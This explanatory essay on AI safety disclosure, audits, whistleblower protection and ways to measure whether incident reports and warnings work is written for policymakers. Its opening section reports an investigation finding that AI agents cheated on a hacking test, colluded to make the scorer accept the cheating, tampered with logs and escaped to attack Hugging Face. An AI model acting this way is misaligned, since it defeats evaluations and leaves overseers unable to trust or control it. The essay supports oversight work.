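After the Hugging Face attack, three outsiders worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days: two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

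The investigators' main contribution was to explain what the agents had been trying to do. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, a developer that only locked away its answer keys would leave the main motive for the attack in place.

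The investigation was narrow. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if all three investigators had worked eight hours a day for all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item, so they must have relied on samples, searches or software. OpenAI dated the incident from 7 to 13 July, and the investigation covered events from 26 June. The models had first reached the internet in May, before either period began, so the report could be entirely accurate about July and still contain little about why OpenAI had let the tests continue.

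Some critics objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted access more like that of US air-crash investigators, who do not need an airline's approval to publish. METR has also called for deeper inquiries, according to The Decoder, in which independent investigators would establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. A customer deciding whether to switch off an agent would need those early findings.

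### Who controls the check

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 relies on public bodies to check what companies claim about their safety practices. However, the law lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. Illinois goes further. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent expert every year to audit their compliance with the state's law, according to National Law Review (2026).

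| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the checker examines | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old rules | The plant | The plant | Emissions, on visits arranged in advance | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's new rules | A central fund | Random assignment | The same, with surprise backchecks | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois's annual audits | The developer | The developer, from experts without financial conflicts | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The state sees a summary and a redacted report, and so does the public |
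| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR, funded mainly by donations | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic's argument, unredacted, and other material it shares | The public |
| The OpenAI investigation | METR, which employed or contracted the investigators | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | The agents' behaviour, over six days on site | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |

Illinois's audits resemble Gujarat's old rules in the two respects that the experiment changed. Illinois requires auditors to be independent, but Gujarat's auditors misreported even though the state recertified them every two years, limited how long they could work for one plant and could ban them for false reports. Publication may make Illinois's auditors more careful, because outsiders can challenge a weak report. But the law has auditors measure compliance largely against the developer's own framework, so a developer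 with a vague framework could get a clean audit.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This could solve much of the problem of selective evidence, since someone who works there every day can come across a test that no report mentions. But the evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them, who can remove them and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. An evaluator whose access the developer can end at any time has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat who hoped to be rehired. A fixed term, payment from a common fund and a right to go directly to a regulator would make leniency less likely.

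### Employees who know what is missing

Employees can expose a selective report without special access, because they may have run the missing test themselves, but they also have the most to lose by speaking up. Illinois will bar developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic AI risk, or a breach of the state's law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and tell staff about their rights.

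SB 53 gives similar protection in California, but only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who saw an agent escape might have to rely on general employment law instead. Protection also depends on what is reported and to whom. An employee who told the hospital group that the model used stored passwords would probably not be reporting a catastrophic risk, and the hospital is not a government authority. She would have a better claim if the developer had broken the law by lying about its safeguards and she reported that to the attorney general.

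An anonymous channel can also fail to hide who used it if only three people knew about the test. Embedded evaluators could help, because an employee could suggest which records to look at without writing a complaint. The evaluator could then report what the records contained without saying who pointed them out.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not share voluntarily. California's case against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges all three kinds of failure, which the state has not yet proven.

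*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI has not given detailed information about dozens of other incidents. If he is right, OpenAI's disclosures are missing or selective. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state claims OpenAI's public assurances were misleading because the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

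OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out. It also said that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour since the attack, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI did not directly answer the claim about its assurances in that reply, but it may dispute the claim in court.

Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". The number is hard to interpret without knowing what he counted, since a blocked attempt to reach a website and a break-in at another company could each count as one incident. The claim about public assurances is easier to test. The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, and can question employees under oath. It could then compare each public assurance with what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. Some employees knew by late May that the models had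 reached the internet, so the state will probably look most closely at any promise of strict control made after that.

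## Measuring whether a disclosure changed anything

A company's safety statements may not have changed anyone's conduct, even if a court finds that they were true. To find out whether a disclosure had an effect, someone has to trace it from the sender to the harm it was meant to reduce and measure each stage separately. The table shows these measurements for a hypothetical warning about stored passwords that a developer sends to 1,000 operators.

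| Stage | Measure | Invented result | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Time from the developer's discovery to the message's arrival | Median of 4 days | An unwatched inbox still counts as delivery |
| Opening | Share of intended readers who opened it | 540 (54%) | Some email software opens messages automatically |
| Understanding | Share who can say what to remove, and from which machine | 400 (40%) | Some readers already knew |
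| Decision | Share who then removed the passwords | 220 (22%) | Some would have done so anyway |
| Developer's conduct | How often the model uses passwords it finds | 3% of test runs, then 0.5% | The developer may have trained the model for that test |
| Harm | Break-ins with stored passwords, per million tasks | 2, then 1 | Such small numbers can halve by chance |

Of the 780 operators who did not act, 460 never opened the message, so clearer wording inside it would not have helped them. Without the second row, the developer might have spent its time rewriting the message.

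Counts of pages published or reports filed don't measure any of these stages. Hugging Face asks people who upload AI models to add a model card, which is similar to a system card but simpler. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, or 43%. By 2025 the share had reached 67%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). But the shortest of those cards had 11 characters and the longest about 2.8 million words, and each counts as one card. The count also doesn't show whether anyone read them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also looks at content, but it doesn't measure what happens after publication either.

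*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that US-listed companies had described to investors in their filings. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the event fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of this drop probably came from companies adding general warnings about AI. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning with details specific to the incident, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

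### Estimating an effect with a comparison group

Some of the 220 operators who removed their passwords would have done so without a warning, and a comparison group helps estimate how many. In another invented case, a developer warns some operators about a software fault but not others.

| Operators | Average repair time before | Average repair time after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 30 days | 18 days | −12 days |
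| Not warned | 30 days | 26 days | −4 days |
| Estimated effect of the warning | | | −8 days |

The operators without a warning also got faster, by four days, perhaps because of news coverage or better repair tools. Subtracting those four days from the warned operators' 12-day improvement leaves an estimated effect of eight days.

This estimate mainly assumes that the first group would also have improved by four days without the warning. That could easily be false. If the developer warned only customers with a security contact on file, those customers may have had more staff and already been improving faster. If they would have reached 22 days anyway, the warning saved four days, not eight.

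The eight-day estimate can also be too low. If warned operators forward the message to operators in the comparison group, that group's 26 days already include some of the benefit. The averages can also mislead if they cover only finished repairs, because they leave out the slowest operators.

An analyst can check whether the two groups' repair times moved together in earlier years, and whether the method finds an effect on a date when nobody sent a warning. The Los Angeles restaurant study failed a similar test. Randomly choosing which operators to warn is better because it removes systematic differences between the groups, though chance differences remain. If the change in repair time has a standard deviation of 20 days, 100 operators in each group would give a 95% range of about 2.5 to 13.5 days for the effect. With 20 in each group, the range would be about −4 to 20 days, so the warning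 might have had no effect.

Measuring a rule's effect also requires figures recorded before the rule starts. New York's and Illinois's reporting laws take effect at the start of 2027, so officials there have little time left to collect those figures.

### What AI studies have measured

Liang and colleagues ran an early trial of AI documentation. In November 2022, one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers then compared these models' weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models, over the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared.

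| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second, a week later | 16 | +29.0% (95% range 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, the combined result is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

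More downloads would not show that people made safer decisions. A good model card might persuade a hospital not to use a model, which would reduce downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that the documentation features most closely linked to popularity are those that help people understand, try and cite a model. Cards may therefore increase downloads by making models easier to use.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of people's choices. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the bad systems had a high-accuracy label too.

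| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with a high-accuracy label was bad | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 0.3, not statistically significant |

The labels did not significantly change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. A study that counted only use, as the Hugging Face trial counted downloads, would have found no effect. The labels helped less as bad systems became more common, because a high-accuracy label then meant less.

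Another group of 30 people could identify with certainty the one good system among nine bad ones, but gave it only about 58% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI. The stakes were about ten US cents per decision, so a business might behave differently.

Understanding a warning can also have little effect on what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were not measurably less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out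 a small effect. The 95% range for the change in how right people felt extends to a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

In the British persuasion experiment, by contrast, telling people about a chatbot's hidden instructions roughly halved its influence. A regulator therefore can't assume that a warning that worked in one setting will work in another, or that readers who pass a comprehension test will act.

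Buyers may value a disclosure enough to pay for it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who chose personalised AI offered more for a privacy label than theory predicted. However, that label guaranteed that no data would leak, which few real labels could do.

None of these experiments used a frontier developer's safety report. No published study appears to measure whether such a report changed the access an operator gave a model, a buyer's choice of developer or a regulator's decision to investigate. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report, so officials sometimes use these documents, but one case cannot show how often. There is a little more evidence on developers' conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which an audit exposed gaps in AI systems' error rates and the providers then narrowed them, but the information came from independent auditors rather than the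 developers.

A disclosure rule can lose political support when there is no evidence that it works. The US health department's technology office, which certifies hospital software, requires model cards for AI tools that support clinical decisions. The cards include a tool's intended use, known risks and outside validation, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026). In December 2025 the office proposed removing the requirement. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, and that the proposal also fitted the White House's policy of deregulation. Better evidence might therefore not have saved the requirement. Still, the lack of evidence doesn't show that the cards are unhelpful, and the office could have tested whether they help by introducing them at some hospitals before others.

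### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents is an unreliable measure of whether a reporting rule works, though regulators will be tempted to use it. The invented figures below show how that number can rise while safety improves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes by AI agents | 100 | 60 |
| Share that developers reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports received | 20 | 36 |

Escapes fell by 40%, but reports rose by 80%. An official who sees only the number of reports would think the problem was getting worse, and a developer that started reporting honestly would look more dangerous than one that kept quiet. Public databases, which depend on the press, don't solve this problem, and according to Allmendinger and colleagues, they also overrepresent incidents from large, English-speaking companies.

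Independent detection can help estimate how many escapes go unreported. Suppose developers report 36 escapes in the second year, and victims and outside researchers discover 15 on their own, nine of which developers had already reported. That suggests a reporting rate of 9 ÷ 15, or 60%, and a total of 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60 escapes. The method assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find reported and unreported escapes. In practice, developers and outsiders probably both notice the most disruptive ones, which makes the estimated reporting rate too high and the estimated total too low.

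Comparing reports by severity can also help. A break-in at another company is harder to hide than a blocked attempt, or near miss, so reports of break-ins should depend less on developers' willingness to report. If near-miss reports double while reports of break-ins fall, better reporting is the more likely explanation for the increase. Officials would need to set the severity categories in advance, or developers could make the mix of reports look better by calling a break-in a near miss.

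Officials should also count the incidents whose cause the same developer had already reported and said it had fixed. An increase in these repeat incidents suggests that the fixes are failing, whether the total number of incidents rises or falls, while an increase in incidents with new causes may mean that the developer is looking harder for problems.

All of these counts need to be divided by the amount of use, because twice as many incidents over four times as many tasks is half the rate. They also need to be grouped by the date the incidents happened, with recent months treated as provisional, because developers have taken weeks or months to discover some incidents.

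### Tests a regulator could run now

A regulator can measure the effect of a new form or warning system by introducing it to some operators before others. With 400 operators, it could randomly assign them to four groups of 100, start one group each quarter, and compare the operators that have started with those still waiting. Waiting operators may prepare early, as hospitals may have done in the Ontario trial, which would make the effect look smaller. This design suits routine documents better than urgent warnings, which it would be wrong to delay for an experiment.

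The same design would work poorly with developers because there are so few. If a regulator picks three of six developers at random to use a new form, there are only 20 possible selections. Even if the form had no effect, the three it picks would all improve more than the other three one time in 20.

Randomising the format of the warning avoids the ethical problem, because every operator still gets the warning. Half could receive a one-paragraph email and half the same facts on the settings page where they grant the model access. A week later, the regulator would check system records, rather than ask operators, to compare how many in each group had removed their stored passwords. If 40% act on the email and 55% on the settings page, the test needs about 170 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many developers have enough business customers to run the test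 themselves.

Regulators can test their own offices with planted reports. An outside team writes realistic incident reports, including some with a serious fact in a dull attachment, and sends them through the normal channel at different hours. The team records how long staff take to open each report and whether the report reaches someone who understands it. The team also needs to plant harmless reports, because an office that marks everything as urgent would otherwise get a perfect score.

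Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and one manager should be able to stop a drill before anyone contacts a supposed victim or shuts down a real system. The office must also remove the planted reports from its statistics. Twenty serious planted reports would give only a rough measure of the catch rate. If staff catch 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. But each of the six missed reports would show where a real one could get lost, and the office could start fixing that the same week.
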